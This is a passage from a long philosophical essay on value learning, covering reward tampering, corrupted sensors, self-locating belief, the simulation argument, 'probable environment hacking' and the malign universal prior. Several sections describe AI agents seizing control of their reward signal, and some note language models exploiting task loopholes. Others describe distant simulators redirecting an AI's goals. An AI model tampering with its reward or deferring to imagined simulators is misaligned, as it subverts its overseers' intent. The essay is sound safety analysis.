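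The third assumption is the most relevant here, and Cohen accepts that it sometimes fails. An agent that has seen only chess positions would find "I get reward for winning" far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that records its wins in a memory cell. An agent that works in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen adds that an agent that dismissed the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable ideas too, which would make it less competent. He gave a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of the relevant agents, and called that figure optimistic. These numbers are his judgments and aren't based on data. His argument about competence seems fair, but it supports only giving the proximal model some weight. A little weight is enough if the agent can easily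 test the models, but otherwise the amount matters a great deal.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and he rejects the picture of an agent that pursues reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time an AI puts trash in a can. This strengthens the AI's habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. The AI may later understand that the button changes its network, but it has no reason to press it, and it may expect that doing so would make it care less about trash.

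Turner also answers the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. He points out that evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but few people try to maximize it.

Cohen replies that some tasks cannot be done well without asking where reward comes from. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. In the first few rounds of each game, it has to form and test hypotheses about what the game rewards. He thinks an agent that has learned to do this would also try it elsewhere. He considers evolution a slow optimizer, which has not yet had time to adapt people to sperm banks. Evolution can test its designs only in the real world,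 whereas a learning algorithm with a world model can also test its agents in imagined situations.

Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different kinds of systems. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his post to "model-free" methods, which adjust a network's behavior without planning in an explicit model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer, would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real systems become more like AIXI as they improve. In a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he maintains that his claim was not about loopholes, so language models that exploit loopholes in their tasks do not refute it.

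Bostrom's value learner weighs explicit hypotheses, as AIXI does, so Turner's main objection gives little reassurance about it. If anything, Turner's point about red objects makes the learner's situation look worse, because the received number is only one of many things that always accompanied what the designers wanted, and the training record gives no way to tell them apart.

### Sensors that may be wrong

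The problem can also arise when the agent doesn't tamper with anything. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, producing the highest possible reading. They distinguish the true reward in each situation from the observed reward, which may differ because of a fault, and ask whether an agent can learn the true rewards from the observed ones.

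An AI agent provably can't find out which possible world is actual if any kind of sensor fault is possible. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 for every hour in the shower and 0 for every hour spent baking cakes. It can't tell whether its sensor is correct or reversed, in which case baking is really worth 1 and showering 0. If it spends *k* of the next 100 hours in the shower and the rest baking, it earns *k* in the world where the sensor is correct and 100 − *k* in the world where it is reversed. The best possible total is 100 in each, so in one of the two worlds the robot must fall at least 50 short. The worst possible robot would fall 100 short. In general, no agent can have a worst-case shortfall less than half that of the worst agent.

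Everitt and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because an observed reward that could mean anything carries no information. Their next result is more troubling for value learners. Suppose the robot can move freely between ten rooms with true rewards from 0.1 to 1, and knows that at most two of its reward readings are wrong. It treats the readings only as evidence of the true rewards. After visiting every room, it settles in the one with the highest expected true reward. But another world could produce the same readings even though that room's true reward is 0.1 and the room with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. There, the robot would get 0.9 less than it could at every step from then on.

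A reward maximizer can do equally badly, so treating the signal as evidence does not protect the agent from such worlds. But this is a worst-case result. If the robot had good reason to consider such a world very unlikely, its choice is the best it can make with the information it has.

An agent can distinguish some of these worlds if it can learn about a situation's value while in a different situation. An ordinary reward learner sees the reward for a situation only while in it, so it never gets evidence that an inflated reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues mention several other kinds of feedback, including stories about situations the agent is not in and careful evaluations by a human supervisor. In their simplest example, there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and the feedback is false in at most one of them. If the agent hears in both rooms that the first is worth 0 and the second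 1, this must be true, because otherwise the feedback would be false in both. An agent that could observe only the value of the room it was in would see the same two numbers, but could not rule out that both rooms were worth 0, or both 1.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if it can travel between all the places and either of two conditions holds. The first is that at most *q* places may give false reports and the agent can observe the value of each situation from more than 2*q* places. True reports then outnumber false ones, so the agent can take a majority vote. The second is that the designers have made a single place safe. Under either condition, the average loss per step of an agent that maximizes expected true reward falls to zero.

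The author of the letter could have used the same method by leaving copies with three people who do not know each other. If forgers swap each copy independently with probability 1/10, and all three copies ask for trees, the odds on trees are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if one forger has access to all three and swaps either all of them or none, the odds are 9 to 1, the same as with a single letter. The copies alone cannot show that the sources are independent, so the agent needs some other reason to believe it. Everitt and colleagues likewise concede that, without a limit on the number of faults, an agent using their method cannot distinguish a world with no faults from one in which every source is wrong in the same way.

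### When the agent does not need to know

An agent doesn't always have to find out which of several worlds that produce the same evidence is actual. If a letter's author requested trees and a forger replaced the letter with a perfect copy, the forgery doesn't change what the agent should do. The agent may also be able to ignore the question when the right utility function differs from world to world.

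Let θ be a hypothesis about everything that the agent's choice cannot affect, such as who wrote the letter, and let Θ contain all such hypotheses that still have positive probability. Let Q_θ(*y*) be the expected value of plan *y* if θ is true, measured by the utility functions that V picks out there. The ambiguity is harmless if some available plan *y*\* is at least as good as every other under every surviving hypothesis:

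$$Q_\theta(y^{*})\ \ge\ Q_\theta(y)\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta\text{ and every available plan }y$$

If a plan *y*\* achieves the highest possible value under every hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for the hypotheses don't affect its choice. Bostrom's rule will also lead the agent to such a plan without any special instruction, because the rule maximizes the average of Q_θ(*y*), weighted by those probabilities. Any plan that matches the average of *y*\* must also achieve the highest possible value under each hypothesis.

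Suppose the only land available is a flood plain beside the town's old school. A new school there would wash away, but trees would protect the old one, so planting them scores 4 on the school function. On dry land, each project would succeed and score 10 on its corresponding function.

| Land | Hypothesis | Value of planting | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood plain | genuine letter, trees | 10 | 0 |
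| Flood plain | forged letter, schools | 4 | 0 |
| Dry land | genuine letter, trees | 10 | 0 |
| Dry land | forged letter, schools | 0 | 10 |

The agent should plant on the flood plain whether or not the letter is genuine. On dry land, no plan is best under both hypotheses, so the ambiguity is harmful. Planting there has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 compared with what the agent could achieve if it knew the truth. More evidence would normally reduce this loss, but no evidence can do so if the worlds are observationally equivalent. The same test, whether one plan is best under every hypothesis, applies when complete knowledge of people's behavior leaves open what they value.

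Two utility functions that look alike may recommend different plans. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy for the true reward "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They show that leaving out some of what matters, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes of roughly equal value, usually fails to produce such a proxy. Ambiguity between utility functions is harmless under a weaker condition, which is that they agree on the best available plan, even if they disagree about all the others.

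A harmless ambiguity can become harmful when an agent becomes more capable. If the agent cannot reach the camera, it can raise the number the camera records only by raising the number on the box. The best plan under both of Cohen's models is then to improve the world, and the agent may behave well for years. Once it can hold up a sheet of paper to the camera, the best plan differs between the models, although the agent's evidence has not changed.

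Cohen says that an agent that stops receiving rewards, and so can never test the two models, should maximize the average of the two goals, weighted by their probabilities. Because the reward always lies between 0 and 1, neither goal can dominate the average through enormous values. A very capable agent might put a 1 in front of the camera and spend vast resources both on protecting it and on improving the world. The loss would be small if there were enough resources for both. The agent with the letter has the resources for only one project, so it has to choose between trees and schools.

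## Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither god knows which of the two he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, so neither could tell where he was looking from.

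The gods already know which possible world is actual, but they lack *self-locating* knowledge, which is knowledge of who, where or when one is. Their situation differs from that of an agent that can't tell a genuine letter from a perfect forgery, because that agent is unsure between two worlds that produce the same evidence.

Lewis described this kind of uncertainty with *centered worlds*. A centered world is a possible world together with one individual in it and a time. The gods divide their probability between two centered worlds that belong to the same possible world. The main rival account, developed by Robert Stalnaker, uses only ordinary possible worlds. Ninan notes in *Self-Location and Other-Location* that Stalnaker later accepted a modified version of Lewis's account.

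### Whose letter, and whose programmers

A value learner can end up in the same position as the gods. For example, a world might contain an eastern and a western town, each with a copy of the same agent and a sealed letter. The eastern letter describes a utility function that favors trees, and the western letter describes one that favors schools. Both agents know this, but they have the same evidence, so neither knows which town it is in. If the value criterion V is "the utility function described by the letter I was given", it picks out the tree function for the eastern agent and the school function for the western agent.

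Bostrom expected the probability that a utility function satisfies V to be 0 or 1 once the world is fully specified. Here the description of the world is complete and the probability can still be one half, because V contains the word "I". Words such as "I", "my", "this" and "now" are *indexicals*, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. A criterion that mentions "my programmers" or "this letter" has a definite meaning only in a centered world. The agent's rule therefore has to add up over positions as well as worlds:

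$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\sum_{w}\sum_{i}P(w,i\mid E,y)\sum_{U}U(w)\,P(V(U)\mid w,i)$$

Here *i* stands for an individual and a time in world *w*.

The designers could try to avoid indexicals by writing "the letter in the eastern town". Both agents would then know that trees are what matters. But neither would know whether it was planting its saplings in eastern or western soil, so either could still choose badly. It is also hard to write a description that fits only one thing. "The letter that this person wrote on that day" fits several letters if the world contains detailed simulations of the person and the day.

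### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) proposes a rule for dividing probability between positions. In its story, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable station on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the station. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil and is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes.

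Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, and nobody can reach him on the moon. If he were sure he was Dr. Evil, he would ignore the message. But he knows that the duplicate has the same memories of growing up as an evil mastermind, and that the duplicate's memories are misleading. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender.

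The rule behind this is Elga's *indifference principle*. He calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals at their centers have experiences that feel exactly alike. He argues that an agent should give similar centered worlds equal *credence*, or degree of belief.

The restriction to a single possible world is important. Elga thinks it reasonable to give very little credence to the hypothesis that nothing exists except one deluded brain in a vat, which conflicts with most of what people believe about the world. He contrasts it with a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that their program is called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man thinks that some of these brains have experiences just like his own, he can't dismiss the idea that he is one of them as a complicated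 theory of the world, because his theory of the world already includes those brains and is the same whether or not he is one of them.

Elga supports the principle with a coin toss. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and both Al and the duplicate will wake up with the same experiences. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up:

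1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and duplicate" is too. The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and since they add up to 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 50%.

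The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga changes the experiment so that only Al wakes up after heads and only the duplicate wakes up after tails. Whoever wakes up then knows that the third claim's supposition is true. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, since someone with Al's memories was going to wake up either way.

Someone who rejects the indifference principle need not accept this. If Al would be 90% sure of being Al when both wake up, his credence in "heads and Al" is 9% and his credence in "tails and duplicate" is also 9%. Learning that only one person woke up would then raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. Whether waking up is evidence about the coin depends on how Al should divide his credence between being Al and being the duplicate, which is what the argument was meant to settle. Still, the expected frequencies support Elga's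 answer. If the researchers ran the changed experiment a thousand times, about a hundred of the thousand people who woke up would do so after heads, so they would be badly calibrated if they were all 50% confident of heads.

The argument works for any two similar positions, so it extends to larger numbers. If an agent knows that there are 99 indistinguishable copies and one original, it should assign a probability of 1 in 100 to being the original. Suppose the original's sealed letter contains an instruction to plant trees, and every copy's letter contains an instruction to build a school. If the right project is worth 10 to each agent and the wrong one 0, planting trees has an expected value of 0.1 and building a school has an expected value of 9.9. The original will therefore build a school, which is the wrong project by its own criterion.

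### Objections to equal credence

Weatherson makes the most detailed criticism in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005). He points out that Elga assumes that two people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence. Timothy Williamson and others think that a person's evidence depends on what they know. If a person knows that they have hands, their evidence rules out that they are a brain in a vat, however many such brains there are. Weatherson does not regard the objection as devastating, because Elga can reject Williamson's theory. The objection would be of little use to an agent anyway, because an agent that consults its evidence cannot check whether it is one of those with knowledge.

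Another objection concerns the word "indistinguishable". Weatherson imagines a thousand duplicates of a student in a ring of colored cells, where each cell looks the same color as the next. The principle seems to require the student to give equal credence to being in either of two neighboring cells, and so to being in any of the thousand, including the red ones. But a student who can see that her walls are green should be sure that she isn't in a red cell. To repair the principle, Weatherson suggests counting two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same positions.

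Infinitely many copies are harder to deal with. If each copy gets the same credence, that credence must be zero, although the agent is certain of being one of them. This violates countable additivity, since infinitely many zeros add up to zero. Weatherson gives the example of Morgan, who has two invisible numbers on her legs. The left number shows which duplicate she is, and the right number shows how often Dr. Evil has wiped her memory. Both can be any whole number. If the left number is 57, only 58 values of the right number are no larger and infinitely many are larger, so the right number is almost certainly larger. The same holds for any other left number. But the same reasoning, starting from the right number, makes the left number almost certainly larger. Weatherson thinks these two inferences are more plausible than a principle of reasoning that forces people to give up one of them.

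He also objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A person who bets on a fair coin faces a risk of known size, but someone who has no idea which of two people they are may have no definite probability of being either one. If he is right, the original among the 99 copies has no probability to put into Bostrom's formula and would need some other rule, such as judging each plan by its worst case.

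Under Elga's principle, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in vats that have his experiences and are tortured if they surrender. He would then be confident that he was one of those brains, and he would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could answer with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", but he does not withdraw the principle.

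### The simulation argument

The best-known application of this kind of reasoning is Bostrom's (2003) *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, which asks how many people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail. He calls a civilization *posthuman* if it has most of the technology that can be shown to be possible given physical laws and limits on materials and energy. Such a civilization could run *ancestor-simulations*, which reproduce the whole mental history of humankind. He roughly estimates that one such simulation would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so the simulation would use at most about a millionth of its capacity for one second.

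Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

$$f_{sim}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,N_I}{f_P\,f_I\,N_I+1}$$

If one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations, the product is 1,000 and f_sim is 99.9%. Because N_I could be enormous, f_sim can be far from 1 only if one of the other fractions is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

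1. f_P is close to 0, so almost no civilizations at our level reach a posthuman stage.
2. f_I is close to 0, so almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim is close to 1, so almost everyone with our kind of experiences lives in a simulation.

The argument does not show which of the three propositions is true, and Bostrom suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly between them. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom (2009) stresses that getting from the third proposition to the belief that one is in a simulation oneself requires a further step, a "bland" indifference principle. According to this principle, a person who knows that a fraction *x* of people are simulated, and has no other information about which group they belong to, should have credence *x* in being simulated. This goes beyond Elga's principle because it also covers people whose experiences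 differ. Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying an unnoticeable genetic sequence. If 30% of the population carries the sequence, a person who hasn't been tested should be 30% confident of carrying it, however different the carriers are in other ways.

Bostrom thinks that even people who accept the third proposition should go on planning much as before, since studying the universe they see is still the best guide to what will happen in it. That seems reasonable for people, who already have their values. But an agent whose criterion is "what my programmers want" could be wrong about who its programmers are. If it is in a simulation, the people it takes for its programmers may be part of the simulation, and whoever runs the simulation may fit the description better. The agent also has a more ordinary reason to wonder whether its surroundings are real, because developers test AI systems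 in artificial environments, and some agents have mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

### Changing an agent's most probable environment

An outsider could exploit this uncertainty. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a distant superintelligence might take control of an AI on Earth without sending it a signal. The superintelligence simulates many copies of the AI, or many systems that the AI cannot tell apart from itself. If the AI considers this likely, it concludes that the most probable cause of its experiences is a simulator. Any part of its goal that refers to the causes of its experiences, such as the programmers behind the keystrokes it receives, then refers to whatever the simulator has put in their place. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment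 hacking".

In the letter example, the distant superintelligence might want every lake covered with plastic shopping bags. It simulates a million agents with sealed envelopes and makes sure the author in each simulation wants the bags. If the agent on Earth divides its credence evenly among all these agents and itself, it assigns a probability of about one in a million to being the agent whose author wrote about trees.

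The agent on Earth can't observe these simulations, so it has to infer them from its own ideas about what distant superintelligences would do. The superintelligence would prefer to be believed without paying for the simulations. Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

1. The agent reasons about the causes of its experiences as part of the physical world, in a way that includes the possibility of being a simulated copy.
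2. The agent thinks that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens in our part of the universe and use a *logical decision theory*. Such a theory tells them to choose as if they were also settling what an accurate model of them would predict, so they have a reason to carry out the simulations that the agent expects.
3. Beliefs about its environment can change what the agent's goal tells it to do.

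A value learner of Bostrom's kind meets the third condition by design, since V picks out different utility functions in different worlds.

Christiano replied on the same page that people can correct a few errors caused by an AI's beliefs about simulations, provided that a handful of errors cannot do serious damage. An AI that is 99.999% sure of being in a simulation could make tens of thousands of errors, which would be dire, but he classifies this as a failure of learning. After a hundred wrong predictions that it was in a simulation, the AI should have learned the general lesson. Christiano considers a learning system seriously defective if it spreads its credence evenly over all observers. AIXI, the ideal reward maximizer, doesn't do this, because it also gives weight to simple predictors that reject the simulation argument.

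How much observation helps depends on what the simulation hypothesis predicts. If it predicts an even chance of a visible intervention at each important decision, 17 decisions without one reduce odds of 99,999 to 1 in favor of a simulation to about even. If it predicts a faithful copy of the real world, the AI may forecast everything correctly and never discover that it has mistaken the simulators for its programmers.

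According to another comment on the page, the belief might not be an error. Simulating an early AI takes few resources, so the superintelligence might really run a million copies. In that case, a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano doubts that such beliefs are simply true or false.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, in a comment quoted in Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, argues that simulators can stop each simulation soon after intervening and start another that matches the real world up to the present. There would then always be plenty of copies of the agent that have seen no intervention yet, so a long uneventful record would not make the agent's position any safer. Wyeth answers that the moments worth intervening in must have short descriptions, and there are only so many of those. Such moments would therefore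 become rare, and the agent would eventually learn, though this might take many years.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AIs so that they don't think about alien civilizations. A commenter on the article about environment hacking calls it futile to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that people can easily imagine. The advice would rule out Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach, which makes the agent's values depend on distant minds from the start. Those minds would have a strong incentive to influence the agent's estimates of what they want.

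### Simulators inside the universal prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that a similar problem affects Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. The prior may be "malign", meaning that programs containing simulators with their own aims might dominate its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the clearest account of the argument.

Suppose an agent uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the evidence simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and picks out the person's keyboard. The second may be shorter, because the laws and starting conditions of the universe may be simpler to state than the details of one room, and the prior doesn't penalize long running times. But picking out the keyboard adds many bits to the program's length.

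A third kind of program simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. They work out that their universe is simple, that other civilizations may use the universal prior to make important decisions, and where in their universe a short program would most likely read its output. The beings then simulate those civilizations and write accurate predictions in those places. When a decision that interests them comes up, such as Xu's example of which program to write and run next, they write a false prediction. If it led people to build an AI with the beings' own values, the beings would gain influence in another universe.

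The program doesn't have to describe the deception, because the beings think of it themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with such beings and a way to read its output. He bases this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He estimates that an agent using the prior for an important decision has at least a million bytes of evidence. The honest programs have to account for all this information, including the fact that someone is using the prior at this spot. The beings' program can leave out part of this information, because the beings look only for spots where someone is using the prior.

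This is consistent with the limit on the total error of Solomonoff's method. If the simulators hold 99% of the weight and make one confidently false prediction, the agent loses about 6.6 bits and the simulators lose almost all their influence. For an actual world with a 1,000-bit program, the limit allows about 150 such errors, and it does not restrict how much harm each one does.

Xu considers several ways the argument could fail. The beings may be unable to control the places that short programs read, for example because these programs start reading long before life evolves. Simulating other universes may take too many of their resources. Beings with different aims might also cancel each other out, although a single simple universe could have most of the influence over a given decision. One can add that the beings can't see their program's output, so they have to guess where to write and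 would probably have to write in many places at once.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They could study only some computable substitute. If this substitute runs many programs, including the one for their own universe, their simulation of it will run more slowly than their universe does. They would then find out what to write only after the time to write it had passed. Any practical substitute would also have to give less weight to slow programs, and a universe that simulates other universes is very slow.

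One commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can often guess what will make a government trust her advice without simulating the government. This fairly answers the point about simulating the prior in full, but it makes the attack less precise. Unlike the expert, who can guess what sounds trustworthy, the beings have to predict a long series of observations correctly before anyone listens to them.

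Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was just good reasoning, so if it gave serious weight to simulators, people should too. He changed his mind because people know that anything making predictions about our universe runs on a physical machine inside it, and the prior leaves this out. Solomonoff's programs could just as well be reading their output from the inside of a star. A program that models our universe directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that the observations come from a robot or a brain. A universe full of beings who care only about decision makers supplies most of this information, so the prior may give it too much weight. Wyeth still sees many obstacles to this scenario. The other universe must be simple, life must evolve there fairly early, and its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit. He guesses that the prior is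 probably not malign in practice.

The dispute also shows that the universal prior doesn't follow Elga's principle. It gives more weight to positions in a universe that can be picked out by shorter descriptions, so two identical copies can get very different credences. For example, when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, people near it would have received more weight because their positions became easier to describe. This example comes from a joke by a friend of the blogger David Matolcsi.

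Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem doesn't depend on the prior. He imagines people asking an honest AI whether they will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with some aliens. The AI concludes that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute to run, and that the simulation's makers want AIs like it to recommend surrender and will make surrender look like a success. It therefore predicts that people will be more satisfied if they surrender. He thinks the people's biggest mistake was asking for a probability instead of an expected value, since a decision in the real world affects far more than one in a small simulation.

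His remedy works for an agent that knows what it values. Suppose again that there are one original and 99 simulated copies. Planting trees is worth 1,000 to the original, who has a real valley, and nothing to the copies. Building is worth 1 to each copy and nothing to the original. Building is the better plan in 99 cases out of 100, but its expected value is only 0.99, against 10 for planting.

The attack can still work on a value learner that weights decisions by their importance. If V is "what my programmers want", it picks out the simulators' utility function for each of the copies, and the simulators may care about the real valley. All hundred agents run the same program on the same evidence, so the original will do whatever the copies do. Suppose the simulators value a school in the real valley at 1,000. An agent that takes the connection between the copies into account will value building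 at 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 and planting at 10. Weighting decisions by their importance protects an agent only if its position doesn't affect which utility function is right.

### What it means for a world to be actual

If the actual world is the possible world the agent is in, the meaning of "actual" depends on who uses it. Lewis (1970) proposed in *Anselm and actuality* that "actual" works like "present". A person who calls a moment present only picks out the moment at which they are speaking, without crediting it with any special quality that other moments lack. "Here" does the same for places. Lewis also came to hold that all possible worlds exist and are as concrete as ours, a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* calls peculiar. On his account, the inhabitants of every world are right to call their own world actual.

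Many philosophers think instead that only one world exists and that the other possible worlds are ways it could have been. On that view, the agent has to find out which description of the world is true and then, as a separate task, which individual in that world it is. It can complete the first task without completing the second, as with the two gods.

On Lewis's view, an agent that asks which world is actual is asking where it is, because the complete list of worlds is the same for everyone. Evidence still rules out every position in which the agent would have observed something else. But Elga divides credence evenly between copies in the same world and not between copies in different worlds, and his reason for treating these two kinds of sceptical hypothesis differently becomes harder to defend. If the brain in a vat in another world is just as real as the maintenance man's brains, it is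 not obvious why it should get less credence. Dividing credence evenly over all worlds isn't possible either, for the reason that troubled Morgan. Lewis answered in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that his view gives nobody a new reason for doubt, because everyone already admits that such deceptions are possible. The agent therefore has the same unequal prior as before, and the question of what its weights represent remains open.

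Wei Dai suggested an answer in 2009, in the post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* If all possible worlds are real, the weights may express how much one cares about each of them. Bostrom's formula permits this reading because it only ever uses the product of a probability and a utility. For any positive number *c(w)*,

$$P(w)\,U(w)=\bigl[P(w)\,c(w)\bigr]\times\frac{U(w)}{c(w)}$$

One agent gives tree worlds a probability of 0.7 and school worlds 0.3, and values success at 10 in either. Its expected value is 7 for planting and 3 for building. A second agent gives both a probability of 0.5, but values success at 14 in tree worlds and 6 in school worlds, so its expected values are the same. An observer could not tell which agent was which from their choices between the two projects.

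On this reading, the agent can still find out which worlds contain an agent with its evidence and what its action would bring about in each of them. There is no further fact about which of these worlds is actual, so greater intelligence could not find it. The weights the agent gives these worlds would be part of what it values, and the designers would have to supply them along with V. An agent that gave most of its weight to worlds run by simulators would care about the wrong worlds, but it would not be making a factual mistake that more evidence could correct.

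## Gathering evidence by acting

An agent can act to learn. Suppose the agent with the envelope may read the letter before it starts work, but doing so reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If it reads the letter, it will certainly choose the right project, so reading first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, while planting at once is worth 7. Bostrom's rule already ranks reading above planting, so the designers don't have to add curiosity as a separate goal.

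Evidence is worth gathering only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can't open the envelope but can question a neighbor of the author, who is right 80% of the time. If he says "trees", the probability of trees rises from 0.7 to 0.90. If he says "schools", it falls to 0.37 and the agent builds a school. Following his advice has an expected value of 8, compared with 7 for planting trees without asking, so the agent should sacrifice up to 1 to ask him. Asking a neighbor who is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the probability of trees would still be 0.61 after he said "schools" and the agent would plant trees anyway.

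### Why free evidence cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Let H*ᵢ* be the hypotheses, E*ₖ* the possible results of looking, and u*ᵢⱼ* the utility of action *j* if H*ᵢ* is true. Good's theorem is then

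$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}\ \ge\ \max_j\sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The left side is for an agent that looks and then picks the best action for each result, and the right side is for one that picks a single action without looking. An agent that looks could still take that single action whatever it sees, so it can't expect to do worse. With the better neighbor, the left side is 8 and the right side is 7. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare choosing an action for each result to a government setting the best tax regime for each state instead of one for the whole country.

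The theorem applies directly to value learners. The text of the letter is a fact about the world, so H*ᵢ* can be the hypothesis that a particular utility function is right.

Good's proof assumes that the agent will update by Bayes' rule and then maximize expected utility. It also assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't affect anything that the success of the actions depends on. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a person choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A free plot summary would spoil the novel, so the person does better without it.

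Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case. A clock has an unmarked face and one hand that can point in 60 directions. A person looking at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Suppose the person can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or "even" that returns a dollar if it wins. After a glance they will always buy the losing bet, so they should not look. The example depends on the disputed view that people can have evidence without knowing what it is. The case seems less worrying for a machine that can store its sensor reading and update on exactly that.

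Agents that judge each plan by its worst case over a set of probability distributions are another exception. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for such agents if they must act on it, but not if they can ignore it.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for an agent that refines its values by reflection. In its example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. They had treated "divide the orange" as a single option when it covered several.

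Suppose the agent's best option is split into two versions that might turn out to differ in value, and the option's present value equals the average value the agent expects it to have after reflection. By the theorem, the expected value of the better version is then strictly higher than the present value. For example, "plant trees" might be worth 7 because it covers a native wood and an orchard. The agent expects one to be worth 9 and the other 5, but doesn't yet know which. If it reflects before choosing, it can expect 9. If each round of reflection reduces value by a fixed amount and is expected to gain less than the round before, the agent should stop when the next expected gain is smaller than that amount. With expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 and a reduction of 0.8 per round, it should reflect twice.

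This result assumes that the refined values are correct. If reflection only added random noise to the value of each version, the agent would still expect the higher of the two numbers to exceed 7, although it would have learned nothing. So the theorem gives an agent a reason to reflect only if it already has grounds to trust its reflection.

### Experiments that cannot be undone

Reading a letter does no damage, but other experiments might. For example, an agent could find out whether a valley's people would miss their forest by cutting it down. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes such irreversible damage by assuming that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

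Without this assumption, requiring an agent to be asymptotically optimal is dangerous. A *policy* is a rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. Tor Lattimore and Hutter call a policy *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its expected future reward and the best still achievable goes to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the gap's average over time go to zero. Both versions compare the agent with the best it can do from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as the trap allows.

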